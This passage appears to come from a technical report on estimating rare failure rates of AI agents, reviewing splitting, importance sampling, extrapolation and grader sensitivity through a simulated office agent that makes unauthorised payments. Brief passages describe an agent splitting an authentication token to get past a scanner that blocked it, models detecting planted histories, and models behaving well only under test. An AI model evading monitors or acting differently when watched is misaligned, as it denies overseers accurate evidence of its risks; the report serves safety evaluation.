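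Yang and colleagues' method, *iterative unalignment*, retrains the model to produce the rare event more often. Each training step rewards a signal related to the event and penalises departures from the original model's token probabilities. The penalty increases when the weights grow too uneven. To check their estimates, they mostly chose simple events whose true probabilities they could calculate accurately from the model's next-token probabilities, such as a given word appearing in a reply of up to 50 tokens. They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion).

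For words with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million on GPT-2 Small, the method used less than 1/800 as much computing as ordinary sampling, including the computing used for training. After training, about 1,100 replies of 50 tokens were enough for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability, whereas ordinary sampling would have needed 92 million.

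The advantage disappears for more common events. When Yang and colleagues required three words to appear in a set order, the method used 35 times less computing at a probability of about 1 in 800,000, but 59 times more at 1 in 400. It would also use more computing at the office target of 1 in 1,000. Training for each single-word event also took 38,400 sampled replies, and running that many office campaigns would be 13 times the size of the ordinary test.

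Choosing the training signal is also difficult. When the target event is a word, the signal is the probability of that word at each step. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the delete command, which is a necessary part of the event. A signal that is too broad only wastes samples, but one that leaves out a way of failing can make that failure almost disappear from the test, and the penalty can't restore it.

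Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used *tilted sampling*, a method from physics that multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with a score. To sample from this tilted distribution, the procedure cuts an existing output at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result according to the change in score. It repeats this with stronger and stronger tilts, then combines all the samples with weights that undo the tilting. The procedure doesn't require access to the model's parameters.

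The test estimated how often TinyStories-8M, a model that writes children's stories, would produce a 100-token continuation that was very hard to read. With about 400 million tokens for each method, tilted sampling reached scores orders of magnitude rarer than ordinary sampling could. Many of the hardest texts were one syllable repeated dozens of times. For the rarest scores, doubling the length of the runs changed some estimates by nearly 100%, so those estimates are probably right only to an order of magnitude.

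The method needs a score that rises gradually towards the event, which a yes-or-no outcome such as an unauthorised payment doesn't provide. Even a related score may not be enough. Yang and colleagues, a rival group, tried tilted sampling on five of their word events, using the word's probability as the score. It gave good estimates for the two most common words, with probabilities of about 6 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. It never produced the three rarer words, so it estimated their probabilities as zero. The test used one fixed set of tilts, and better tuning might have helped.

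None of the four studies of language models tested an agent over several sessions. Kim and colleagues used single questions, and the other three studies used single replies. Uesato and colleagues tested agents that act, but each episode started fresh. Angell and colleagues outlined an extension to conversations but left it to future work. In it, a simulated user writes each new message, and the weights from all the model's replies are multiplied together. Over a month of office sessions, that product would be very hard to keep stable.

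## Testing from saved intermediate states

A developer can also observe more failures, without changing the probability of any event, by saving campaigns that are partway to a failure, copying them, and letting each copy continue as it would in ordinary use. A simulated office suits this well because the developer can save the agent's memory, mailbox and calendar after any session and restart from there. Copying every campaign weakened the test in the earlier branching example, so it is better to copy only those that show a warning sign.

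### Multilevel splitting

A *milestone* is an intermediate step that a campaign must pass before the final event can occur. Suppose the office agent makes an unauthorised payment only after it has stored a false rule about whom to pay and then drafted a payment that follows the rule. One campaign in ten passes the first milestone, a tenth of those pass the second, and a tenth of those end in the payment. The probability of the payment is the product of the three:

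P = 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

*Multilevel splitting* estimates each factor separately. López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, sets out the steps for a simulated wireless network. With 300 runs per stage, the office version would go as follows:

1. Run 300 campaigns until each one passes the first milestone or reaches session 20. Save the complete state of each campaign that passes, at the moment it does so. There should be about 30.
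2. Draw 300 times at random from the saved states, so that each is copied about ten times. Continue every copy with fresh randomness until it passes the second milestone or reaches session 20.
3. Do the same from the second milestone to the payment.
4. Multiply the three observed shares.

If p is the probability of getting through a stage and M is the number of runs in it, each stage adds about (1 − p)/(p × M) to the squared relative error. Here that is 0.9/(0.1 × 300), or 0.03 per stage and 0.09 in total, so the standard error is about 30% of the estimate. With 900 ordinary campaigns, it would be about 105%, and there would be a 41% chance that none of them contained the payment. Reducing the standard error to 30% would take about 11,100 ordinary campaigns. The 900 split runs also use fewer sessions, because those in the second and third stages start partway through the month.

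The gain depends on where the milestones are. If the three probabilities were 1/2, 1/2 and 1/250, the product would still be 1 in 1,000, but the standard error would be about 91%, hardly better than ordinary sampling. There would also be a 30% chance that no run got through the last stage, leaving an estimate of zero. López also warns against a long series of easy stages, which adds computation. Parulekar and Liu use an adaptive version that sets each threshold from the scores of the current runs. Like tilted sampling, this version needs a score that rises gradually as a run approaches the event.

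### Copies that share a past

The 30% figure does not account for the history that copies of one saved state share. In the office example, the 300 runs in the last stage start from only about 30 saved states. Even if all copies were equally likely to succeed, the 30 or so payments at the end would trace back to about 14 of the 30 campaigns that first stored a false rule. If some false rules are much more dangerous than others, the payments trace back to even fewer campaigns.

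This matters most when no run ends in a payment. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 1% for the last factor, and multiplying by 1/100 for the first two factors gives an overall bound of 1 in 10,000. But if the outcome depends entirely on the saved state, the 300 runs count as only 30, for the same reason that the design effect reduces the sample size for templates. The overall bound is then about 1 in 1,000, without allowing for uncertainty in the first two factors.

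Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015) proved in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* that a correctly programmed adaptive version gives the right answer on average, whatever measure of progress it uses. But their experiments show that this average can depend on very rare tests. They simulated a particle that could travel from one valley to another through either of two channels. When they measured progress by distance from the start, about half of the successful tests sent all their copies through one channel and about half through the other. When they used horizontal position instead, fewer than 0.1% of the successful tests used only the upper channel, but these supplied about three quarters of the average estimate. A researcher who repeated the test a hundred times would probably have missed them and got far too low an estimate.

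An office agent could have the same difficulty. Many campaigns might store a vague note that seldom leads to a payment, while a few store a plain instruction that usually does. If testers copied saved states at random, most runs would start from vague notes. Bréhier and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several measures of progress until the resulting confidence intervals overlap.

Using too few copies also makes an underestimate more likely. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) shows that in an idealised case with a very rare event, the estimates follow a log-normal distribution, so most are somewhat low and a few are much too high. For a probability of 1 in 1,000, the median estimate under its formula is about 30% too low with ten copies and about 1% too low with 300.

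### Weighted Ensemble sampling

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to single replies. The method starts many replies to the same prompt and gives each an equal share of the total probability. At set points, it sorts the unfinished replies into groups and copies or drops replies until every group has about the same number. The replies in a group then divide that group's probability equally. For example, if 90 of 100 unfinished replies look harmless and 10 look suspicious, the method continues with 50 of each, so each harmless one has 1.8% of the probability and each suspicious one 0.2%. The estimated probability of a harmful reply is the total probability of the finished replies that are harmful.

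The unaltered model generates every token, so the method needs no importance weights. The estimate is unbiased no matter how the method forms the groups, but bad groups make it very noisy. The best versions sorted unfinished replies at first by the model's internal activations, and later by the score that defined the harmful event.

One test used TinyStories-33M, a small story-writing model, and a prompt that led to a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. With 14,336 samples per run, the average of 40 runs was within 1% to 4% of that rate for the two best versions. The average was 50% off when sorting by the toxicity score alone and 73% off with random groups, where 91% of runs returned zero.

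Those percentages make the method look more precise than it is. The reference figure came from about a million ordinary samples, which at that rate contained only 13 toxic stories, so its standard error is about 28%. Individual runs of the best versions also varied by more than the probability they were estimating. Efficiency is a fairer measure. The best versions did as well as ordinary sampling with about twice as many samples. Sorting by score alone did only as well as ordinary sampling with 0.38 times as many, so ordinary sampling would have been better.

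On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the version that used activations had errors of 14% to 26% in three categories, where probabilities ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%. Sorting by score alone gave errors of 32% to 61%. These are averages of only five runs.

Liu and colleagues also widened the definition of a toxic story after generating the samples. The versions that used activations still gave estimates within about 2% of the reference under the widest definition. Two methods that steer the model towards the original event, including the one by Angell and colleagues, gave estimates about 60% too low. A developer who later adds a new kind of severe action to the list could therefore reuse the saved runs, provided the records show whether that action occurred.

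Nobody has shown that the method works for agents over several sessions. With a hosted model, an office developer would have to sort campaigns by something visible, such as what the agent has written in its memory.

### Starting from prepared states

Splitting works only if some campaigns reach each milestone unaided. If none do, the tester can build the intermediate state by hand, as Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind did in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). In their study, "success" means that an agent completes a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources for itself, so underestimating the probability of success makes the agent look safer than it is.

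Their *milestone method* divides the task into ordered steps, places the agent at the start of each step as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates. In a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at every milestone. Each model's 40 failures gave a 97.5% upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on its chance of completing the task in one try. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would have given a limit of about 9%. The 1 in 2,700 limit is Bayesian and assumes that every success rate at each milestone was equally likely before the test.

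In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) checked the method on ten harmless tasks that agents could sometimes complete. The tasks involved running code and solving logic and mathematics problems, and most used GPT-4o. The researchers ran each whole task and each milestone 100 times, starting later milestones from states that earlier successful runs had reached. The true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for one task when success required passing every milestone in order, and for seven when it required only a correct final answer. In the second case, the method consistently underestimated the success rate.

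The difference arose because agents could reach the right answer without following the prescribed steps. The researchers had chosen tasks in which each step depended on the last, so the difference is likely to be larger for open-ended work. An agent debugging a large program, for instance, may have several sensible places to start. Højmark and colleagues suggested drawing on methods from rare-event sampling, including weighted ensembles, which Liu and colleagues later tried on single replies.

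### What a failed attempt erases

The 1 in 2,700 limit applies to a single try at the task, but an office agent can try again every working day. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, worked out how the risk grows with repeated attempts. In their model, an agent must pass k milestones in order and has B attempts in total, each a try at the next milestone. The risk depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails.

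Under *full reset*, every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. It can finish only with k successes in a row. Under *full retention*, a failure costs one attempt and nothing else, so any k successes among the B attempts are enough. If every milestone has a small success probability p, and the overall risk is also small, then for large B the two risks are approximately

full reset: B × p^k

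full retention: (B × p)^k / k!

With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the first risk but multiplies the second by 16.

The exact bound comes from counting the patterns of successes that complete the task. Suppose an agent has 20 attempts to reach four milestones, and each success has a probability of at most *p*. Under full reset, the four successes must be consecutive, so they can begin at any of 17 attempts. Each of these 17 patterns has a probability of at most *p*^4, so the total risk is at most 17 × *p*^4. Under full retention, the successes can fall on any four of the 20 attempts, which gives 4,845 patterns. An agent might instead keep some progress, but only at certain checkpoints. If these divide a task with *k* milestones into *a* segments, and the agent has *B* attempts, there are as many patterns as ways to choose *a* items from *B* − *k* + *a*. The table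 assumes *p* is 1%.

| What a failure erases | Patterns in 20 attempts | Upper bound on risk |
|---|---|---|
| All progress | 17 | 1.7 in 10 million |
| Progress since a checkpoint after the second milestone | 153 | 1.5 in 1 million |
| Nothing | 4,845 | 4.8 in 100,000 |

Adding the probabilities of the patterns requires every attempt to have a success probability of at most p, whatever happened before it. The attempts don't need to be independent.

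Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues then asked what could be concluded from ten failed runs at each of four milestones, using the "Implement paper" record as an example. If p is the chance of success at a milestone, the chance that all 40 runs fail is the product of (1 − p)^10 over the four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, the test can't rule out any set of success probabilities that gives this result at least a 2.5% chance. Among those sets, the chance of four successes in a row is highest when every p is 8.8%, where it is about 6 in 100,000.

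Under full reset, the counting bound shows that the risk is at or below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer search using the exact risk extends this to 185. Under full retention, the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts. The gap widens with more testing, as this table shows. It uses the counting bound for full reset and an exact calculation for full retention.

| Failed runs at each of four milestones | Attempts covered, full reset | Attempts covered, full retention |
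|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of runs roughly halves the highest plausible p. Four successes in a row then become about 16 times less likely, so full reset allows about 16 times as many attempts at the same risk. Full retention allows only about twice as many. To show that the risk over a million attempts is below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 1,200 failed runs under full reset and 16 million under full retention.

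Because its state persists, an office agent is much closer to full retention. A false rule in its memory, a draft payment or a newly granted permission is still there the next morning. A memory system that loses entries would erase some of this progress, but changes in the environment usually last until someone reverses them. Suppose the agent makes one attempt per session for 20 sessions. The record of ten failed runs at each milestone would bound the risk at about 0.1% under full reset and 9% under full retention. A developer who assumed that each session starts afresh could understate the bound about 90-fold. For the same reason, clearing drafts and temporary permissions every night could reduce the risk considerably, even if the agent behaved no better in any one session.

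Under full retention, testing from saved states still seems to require far fewer sessions. For four milestones and 20 attempts, 33 failed runs at each milestone would bound the risk below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. If each run lasts one session, that is 132 sessions, compared with 59,900 for the ordinary test. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the assumptions that justify multiplying the probabilities.

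### When multiplying gives the wrong answer

One assumption is that an agent in a prepared state is at least as likely to take the next step as an agent that got there by itself. Small details can make this false. For example, some notes in Leong's experiment asked someone to verify the forwarding rule. If a tester planted a note like that and found no failures, the result wouldn't apply to agents that had stored the rule as a plain instruction. Agents may also learn from failed attempts and do better on the next, which a set of fresh runs can't show.

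The model may even detect that someone has inserted or edited text in its past output, an ability called *prefill awareness*. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models can do this at above-chance rates, including in tests with realistic transcripts. A model that detects a planted history may refuse to continue it, and the tester would count the refusal as safe behaviour. Splitting largely avoids this problem because the agent produced the saved history itself.

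The cap on success probabilities must also hold after every possible history, not just on average. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show why with an example in which all attempts share a hidden cause. Suppose 1% of offices have a faulty setting, and the agent passes every milestone at the first attempt in those offices but never passes any elsewhere. If each test run starts in a newly drawn office, the tester will measure a success rate of 1% at each milestone. For a task with two milestones and two attempts, multiplying these rates gives a risk of 1 in 10,000, but the true risk is 1 in 100. With four milestones and four attempts, multiplying gives 1 in 100 million, and the true risk is still 1 in 100.

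A record with no successes can't reveal such a cause, since 40 runs would all miss the faulty setting 67% of the time. If the developer can't rule out a shared cause, the 40 runs support only a bound of about 9%, the same as 40 ordinary runs. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a similar result by Bishop and Povyakalo for software that fails only when all its components fail. If the component failures can depend on one another in any way, testing the components separately has no advantage over testing the whole system.

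Splitting handles this example correctly if the setting is part of the saved state. Of 300 campaigns, about three would pass the first milestone, and every copy of those three would pass the rest, so the estimate would be about 1%. But if the tester restores the agent's memory into a standard office without the faulty setting, the copies lose the cause of the failure and the estimate is wrong again. The saved state must therefore include the whole environment.

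The remaining assumption is that the listed milestones are the only route to the harm. An office agent might pay the wrong company because of a stored rule, but it might also misread an invoice and make the wrong payment immediately. If the second error occurred in 1 campaign in 500, the agent would have twice its target failure rate, even if a perfect test showed that the stored-rule route's risk was below 1 in 10,000. The developer still needs ordinary full-length campaigns to support the overall claim, because their results include severe actions reached by any route.

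## Extrapolating from measurable rates to rarer ones

Importance sampling and splitting make the rare failure appear more often in the test, but extrapolation can estimate its rate without the failure appearing at all. The tester measures failure rates at settings where failures are common, fits a line or curve to them, and extends it to settings where failures are too rare to count. If an agent fails in 10% of campaigns at one setting, 1% at the next and 0.1% at a third, the tester would estimate 0.01% at a fourth without running any campaigns there.

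A tester can extrapolate from a few queries to many, from a less safe version of a model to a safer one, or from short campaigns to long ones. Researchers have tried the first two on single replies with fair success. Developers worried about delayed failures would most like to extrapolate to longer campaigns, but that method has the least evidence behind it.

### To more queries

A model that refuses a request 999 times may comply the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a given query produces a certain behaviour its *elicitation probability*. This number is informative even if the behaviour never occurs in the test, because a query at 1 in 1,000 is much closer to causing trouble than one at 1 in a billion. Their forecast takes four steps:

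1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each evaluation query and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share S of all queries that would score at least as high. With 1,000 queries, S is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score, 2 in 1,000 for the second, and so on.
3. Fit the straight line ln S = aψ + b to these ten points.
4. Set S to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back to a probability. The result is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries in deployment.

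The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a sample follow one of three patterns. In the one called Gumbel, ln S is roughly linear in the score, so the logarithm of p shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries. If the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1 million and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1 in 10,000, the exponent falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3. The line then gives an exponent of 2.67 for the riskiest in 10,000 queries (about 1 in 460) and 1.78 for the riskiest in 100,000 (about 1 in 60).

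The worst query can be far riskier than the average one. The office developer's campaign failure probability averages over all scenarios, and in this example that average would be about 1 in 750,000. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n replies shows the behaviour, which is closer to what a developer needs.

They tested the method mainly on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In the main test of worst-query risk, which used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries, 72% of forecasts were that close and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three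 orders of magnitude on average.

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they give no uncertainty estimates. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can be wrong even when the distribution is the same. It divides the forecast's error into random noise, curvature in the true relation, and the effect of rare kinds of query that the test set missed by chance. Missing a kind of query always lowers the forecast. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

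They also fine-tuned models to make the forecast more accurate, which cut its squared error about 60-fold in a game where the model had to keep a password secret. But they warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

The office developer would struggle to use this method on whole campaigns. A model's token probabilities give the elicitation probability of a fixed reply, but a campaign can fail in too many ways for the developer to add up their probabilities. The developer would have to run each scenario repeatedly instead, and measuring a probability of 1 in 1,000 for a single scenario would take more campaigns than the entire ordinary test. The method looks more practical for one decision in a saved campaign, such as whether to approve a payment.

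The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* has the more ambitious goal of estimating the probability of catastrophic output without finding any input that causes it. This probability is P[C(M(x)) = 1], where x is a random input, M(x) is the model's output and C is a detector that marks catastrophes. One reason for this approach is that a model that deliberately behaves well in tests might misbehave too rarely for any search to find an example.

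The center hopes to infer the probability from the network's internal structure. In its example, the detector fires only when an action is extreme in 20 respects at once. If the internal feature behind each respect is active 1% of the time, multiplying the 20 rates gives an estimate of 1 in 10^40. This assumes the features are independent, much as multiplying milestone rates assumes the milestones have no shared cause. In the center's experiments, methods based on internal structure had not beaten importance sampling.

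Parulekar and Liu examined an existing method that makes a similar assumption. It splits each of n recorded activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part to produce n² artificial activations. The parts are not independent in language models, so the method tended to overestimate rare probabilities.

### To a safer version of the model

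Developers often have a less safe version of their model, such as an earlier checkpoint. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri use such a version to estimate how often the safer one fails. They take Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a copy with its tendency to refuse removed. At each token, they blend the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model turns into token probabilities. A weight α controls the blend, from 0 for the altered copy to 1 for the original.

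The procedure lowers α until the blend complies with a harmful request at least half the time, then raises α in steps back towards the original and measures the compliance rate at each step. Below 50%, the logarithm of this rate falls roughly linearly as α rises, so the method extends the line to α = 1 to estimate the rate there. Pernice and Aranguri found this pattern by experiment and caution that it may not hold elsewhere.

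They tested it on harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. With up to 30 times fewer rollouts, the method was as good as ordinary sampling at separating requests that succeeded at least once in 100,000 tries from those that never did. This comparison measures how well the method ranks requests. A method that overestimated every rate by a factor of 100 would get the same score, so the result doesn't show how accurate the estimated rates are.

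ALE, the method by Reichherzer and colleagues for comparing two code-writing models, starts from the change that safety training made. In the *amplify* step, it reverses that change and pushes past the original model:

ln p(α) = ln p(base) + α × [ln p(base) − ln p(tuned)] − constant

The formula applies to every possible next token, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the safety-trained model, setting it to 0 gives the base model, and higher values make the suppressed failure more common.

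The *locate* step finds a value of α where failures are frequent but the log failure rate still rises linearly. ALE samples outputs at many values of α and measures how far their distribution differs from the base model's. It converts this distance into a rough proxy for the failure rate, so nobody has to label these outputs as failures or successes.

In the *estimate* step, a program labels about 1,000 new outputs at the chosen value. The share that fail gives the rate there. For the slope, ALE calculates how quickly each failing output's log-probability changes with α and takes the average, which equals the slope of the log failure rate. One value of α is therefore enough to draw the line:

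P(target) = P(measured) × exp[−slope × distance in α]

In the secret-token task, 124 of 1,024 outputs (about 12%) failed at α = 4.5. The safety-trained model is 5.5 units away. If the slope were 1.5, the model's estimated failure rate would be about 3 in 100,000. With a slope of 1.7, it would be about 1 in 100,000, so an error of 0.2 in the slope changes the estimate about threefold.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 targets, each a failure rate of one model on one coding task. For 37 targets, the ALE estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count, at rates down to about 1 in 100,000. All 41 targets had at least five directly counted failures, so the comparison doesn't cover rates too low to count directly.

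The worst underestimate was for a task that converts a data file. The direct count was 8 failures in 100,000 rollouts, and ALE estimated about 1 in 100,000. Safety training had taught the model to use a safe file loader. All eight failing programs used it but mishandled an error, and only one matched any program among the amplified failures, so ALE had mostly measured a different kind of failure. The worst overestimate was five times too high.

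ALE also gave no estimate for one pair of models, because 698 of 1,024 amplified outputs failed and the rate was close to levelling off. Without the rule against estimating in such cases, its estimates would have been 11 and 71 times too high. The researchers added that rule after collecting the direct counts for this pair, so the case doesn't show that the rule would prevent similar errors for other pairs.

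Both methods need the full token probabilities of two related models, which usually rules out hosted models. ALE also works only for failures that the safety training made rarer. The evidence for ALE comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code from fixed prompts.

For the office agent, whether this method needs fewer campaigns than the ordinary test would depend on the target rate. ALE's unlabelled scans of the shorter coding tasks took between 1,664 and 2,944 rollouts. If the office agent needed as many campaigns as ALE needed rollouts, the scan and the labelled batch together would take about 2,700 to 4,000 campaigns, which is little or no improvement on the ordinary test's 2,995. At a target of 1 in 100,000, where the ordinary test needs about 300,000 campaigns, the reduction could be large.

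Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying their method to whole evaluations, including multi-turn conversations, but they haven't tested this. A month of office work would be a severe test, because the altered probabilities would affect every token the agent writes. An amplified agent might fail in its first session, long before the stored notes that cause the original agent's failures could have any effect.

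### To longer campaigns

Short campaigns can't distinguish between agents that start to differ only later. The two agents below have the same hazard for five sessions.

| Agent | Hazard, sessions 1–5 | Hazard, sessions 6–20 | Failed by session 5 | Failed by session 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.025% | 0.10% |
| Rising | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.025% | 1.5% |

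A million five-session campaigns would produce about 250 failures for either agent, spread evenly over the sessions. A constant-hazard model would fit both agents' data very well and predict that 0.10% of campaigns fail by session 20. That prediction is right for the first agent but 15 times too low for the second. Fitting a Weibull curve instead wouldn't help, because the two agents' data would still look alike.

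Extrapolating from short campaigns to longer ones is hardest because later sessions contain conditions that short campaigns never reach. For example, a five-session campaign ends before the month-end summary. When a tester extrapolates to more queries, the new queries come from the same distribution as the old ones, and in the model-blending experiments, every version of the model faces the same prompt.

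Task success rates give some idea of how large extrapolation errors can be. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. If a task four times as long were equivalent to four short ones in a row, it would have completed 0.758^4, or 33%, of those longer tasks, but it completed 22%. Mistral Nemo completed 12% of the medium tasks, compared with a predicted 29%.

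Khanal and colleagues' table gives mixed support for their conclusion that reliability falls faster than a constant failure rate implies. The same calculation predicts that DeepSeek V3 would complete 74% of the long tasks, but it completed 85%, so the prediction errors went in both directions. The longer tasks were also different tasks, so length may not explain the errors. None of the agents' failures was a harmful action.

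A model can be less reliable on the first steps of a long task than on the same steps in a short one. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B chains of 24 and 48 arithmetic steps, with the 24-step version identical to the first half of the 48-step version. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A follow-up experiment suggested that most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

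Office campaigns can avoid this problem if nothing in the early sessions reveals how long the campaign will last. The developer can check by comparing failures through session 5 in campaigns planned for 5 sessions and for 20, as Zhao did for the first 24 steps. Agreement would show that the short campaigns are a fair sample of early sessions, but it wouldn't provide evidence about later ones, such as session 15.

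### Checking the line against direct counts

An extrapolated estimate is not an upper confidence bound, even with an interval, because it depends on the fitted relation continuing beyond the measured range. The bound from 2,995 clean campaigns requires only that the campaigns are independent and representative. The usual interval for an extrapolation covers random error in the measured rates and slope, but not the possibility that the true relation curves away from the fitted line. For ALE's worst underestimate, the 95% interval ran from 0.06 to 0.26 times the direct count, so it excluded the correct value. More amplified samples would have narrowed the interval but not corrected the underestimate.

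A developer can test an extrapolation by holding out some conditions where the failure rate can be measured directly, forecasting that rate, and then counting failures. Suppose the developer fits a line to settings where the agent fails in 30%, 10% and 3% of campaigns, and the line predicts 1% at the next setting. In 2,000 campaigns there, about 20 should fail. If 60 fail, the line is clearly wrong. The test should also cover as large a drop in the failure rate as the final forecast does, because a line that holds down to 1 in 1,000 may bend before 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 100,000, seeing even ten failures takes about a million campaigns.

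A method's record on held-out cases is only a sample of its performance. Four of ALE's 41 estimates were off by more than a factor of three. If the 41 were independent, the upper confidence bound on the share of similar estimates that miss by that much would be about 21%. Many share models and prompts, so the real uncertainty is larger. Multiplying every estimate by ten would have covered all of ALE's underestimates, but that margin may not be enough for a new kind of failure.

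Underestimates are usually worse for safety than overestimates, and Parulekar and Liu show that this can change which method scores best. They designed a score that lets the user set the penalty for each kind of error and still works when an estimate is zero. With roughly equal penalties, their splitting method did best overall. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the method that recombines activations could score best because it tends to overestimate. A developer should therefore choose the penalties before seeing the results.

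None of these studies validated an extrapolation on an agent that works over several sessions. Jones and colleagues used single queries, Pernice and Aranguri used single replies, and ALE's tests used short programs. Schwarzer and Niekum included a simulated agent that had to cross a grid without hitting traps, but nothing carried over from one grid to the next.

The office developer could begin with a minor failure that is common enough to count, such as sending calendar invitations without asking. The developer would use the first five sessions of the existing full-length campaigns to forecast the rate at session 20, then compare the forecast with the observed rate. A good match would support the forecast for calendar invitations, but unauthorised payments could still follow a different curve if they depend on a month-end request.

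## From the tested rate to the rate in deployment

A record of 2,995 clean campaigns means that the *grader* (the person, program or model that decides whether a campaign contains a failure) reported no severe action in a simulated office. The grader may have missed one, and a real office may differ from the simulated one in ways that change how often the agent fails.

### Missed failures and false alarms

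A grader's *sensitivity*, s, is the share of real failures that it reports. Its *false-positive rate*, f, is the share of clean campaigns that it wrongly reports as failures. If a share p of campaigns contain a failure, then

reported rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

When the grader reports no failures in n campaigns, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n on the reported rate. The reported rate is at least s × p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/(n × s). The office developer therefore needs 3,328 campaigns without a report, instead of 2,995, if the sensitivity is 90%, and 5,990 if it is 50%.

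False alarms mainly affect agents that rarely fail. Suppose the office agent fails in 1 campaign in 10,000, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In a million campaigns, the grader flags 90 of the 100 real failures and about 1,000 campaigns with no failure, so only about 8% of the flagged campaigns are real failures. A test of 2,995 campaigns produces three false alarms on average, and if the test plan allows no flagged campaigns, the agent has a 96% chance of failing the test.

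The developer could try to correct for false alarms by solving the equation for p, which gives p = (reported rate − f)/(s − f). But the developer would need to know f to much better than 1 in 1,000, and measuring it that well takes many thousands of campaigns already known to be clean. Having people check the few campaigns that the grader reports is easier, but reviewers may also dismiss some real failures. If they confirm 90% of the real failures they see, the overall sensitivity drops from 90% to 81%.

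The developer estimates the grader's sensitivity by showing it campaigns known to contain a failure. A grader with a sensitivity of only 74% would catch ten out of ten about 5% of the time, so ten catches without a miss show with 95% confidence only that sensitivity is at least about 74%. Showing that it is at least 90% takes 29 catches without a miss. If the developer splits the permitted 5% error equally between the grader's sensitivity and the campaigns, and the grader catches all ten known failures, the test needs 5,333 clean campaigns. If the grader catches all of 100 known failures, the test needs 3,826.

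Known failures are also a biased sample, because either the testers planted them or somebody noticed them. Unnoticed failures are probably harder to spot, so the measured sensitivity is likely to be too high. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, notes that its rate of confirmed bad conversations depends on how many the first screening catches, and calls the rate "conservative" for that reason. The rate is conservative as a count of proven cases, but it is not a cautious basis for a safety claim because it tends to understate how often failures occur.

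### When cause and harm lie in different sessions

Delayed failures are harder to grade because the harmful action can look normal in the session where it happens. Suppose that in session 20 the office agent pays a company that its notes list as the approved supplier. A grader that reads only that session sees an agent following a rule. The grader has to read session 1 to learn that the rule came from an imported note and that no employee approved it.

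OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the same difficulty within one long task. A scanner blocked an agent's command for containing an authentication token, so the agent split the token in two and rejoined the pieces when the program ran. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to judge the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look acceptable on its own.

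A grader's sensitivity may be much lower for slow failures than for the quick ones on which it was measured. Suppose the grader catches 90% of failures whose cause lies in the same session, but 30% of those with an earlier cause. If all of the agent's failures are slow, 2,995 campaigns without a reported failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.33%, three times the bound calculated with 90% sensitivity. The known failures used to check the grader should include some with long delays.

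For some actions, the developer does not need to trace the cause. A program can compare every payment with a log of employees' approvals and flag any payment that has no approval. It is harder to determine this way whether an attachment was confidential.

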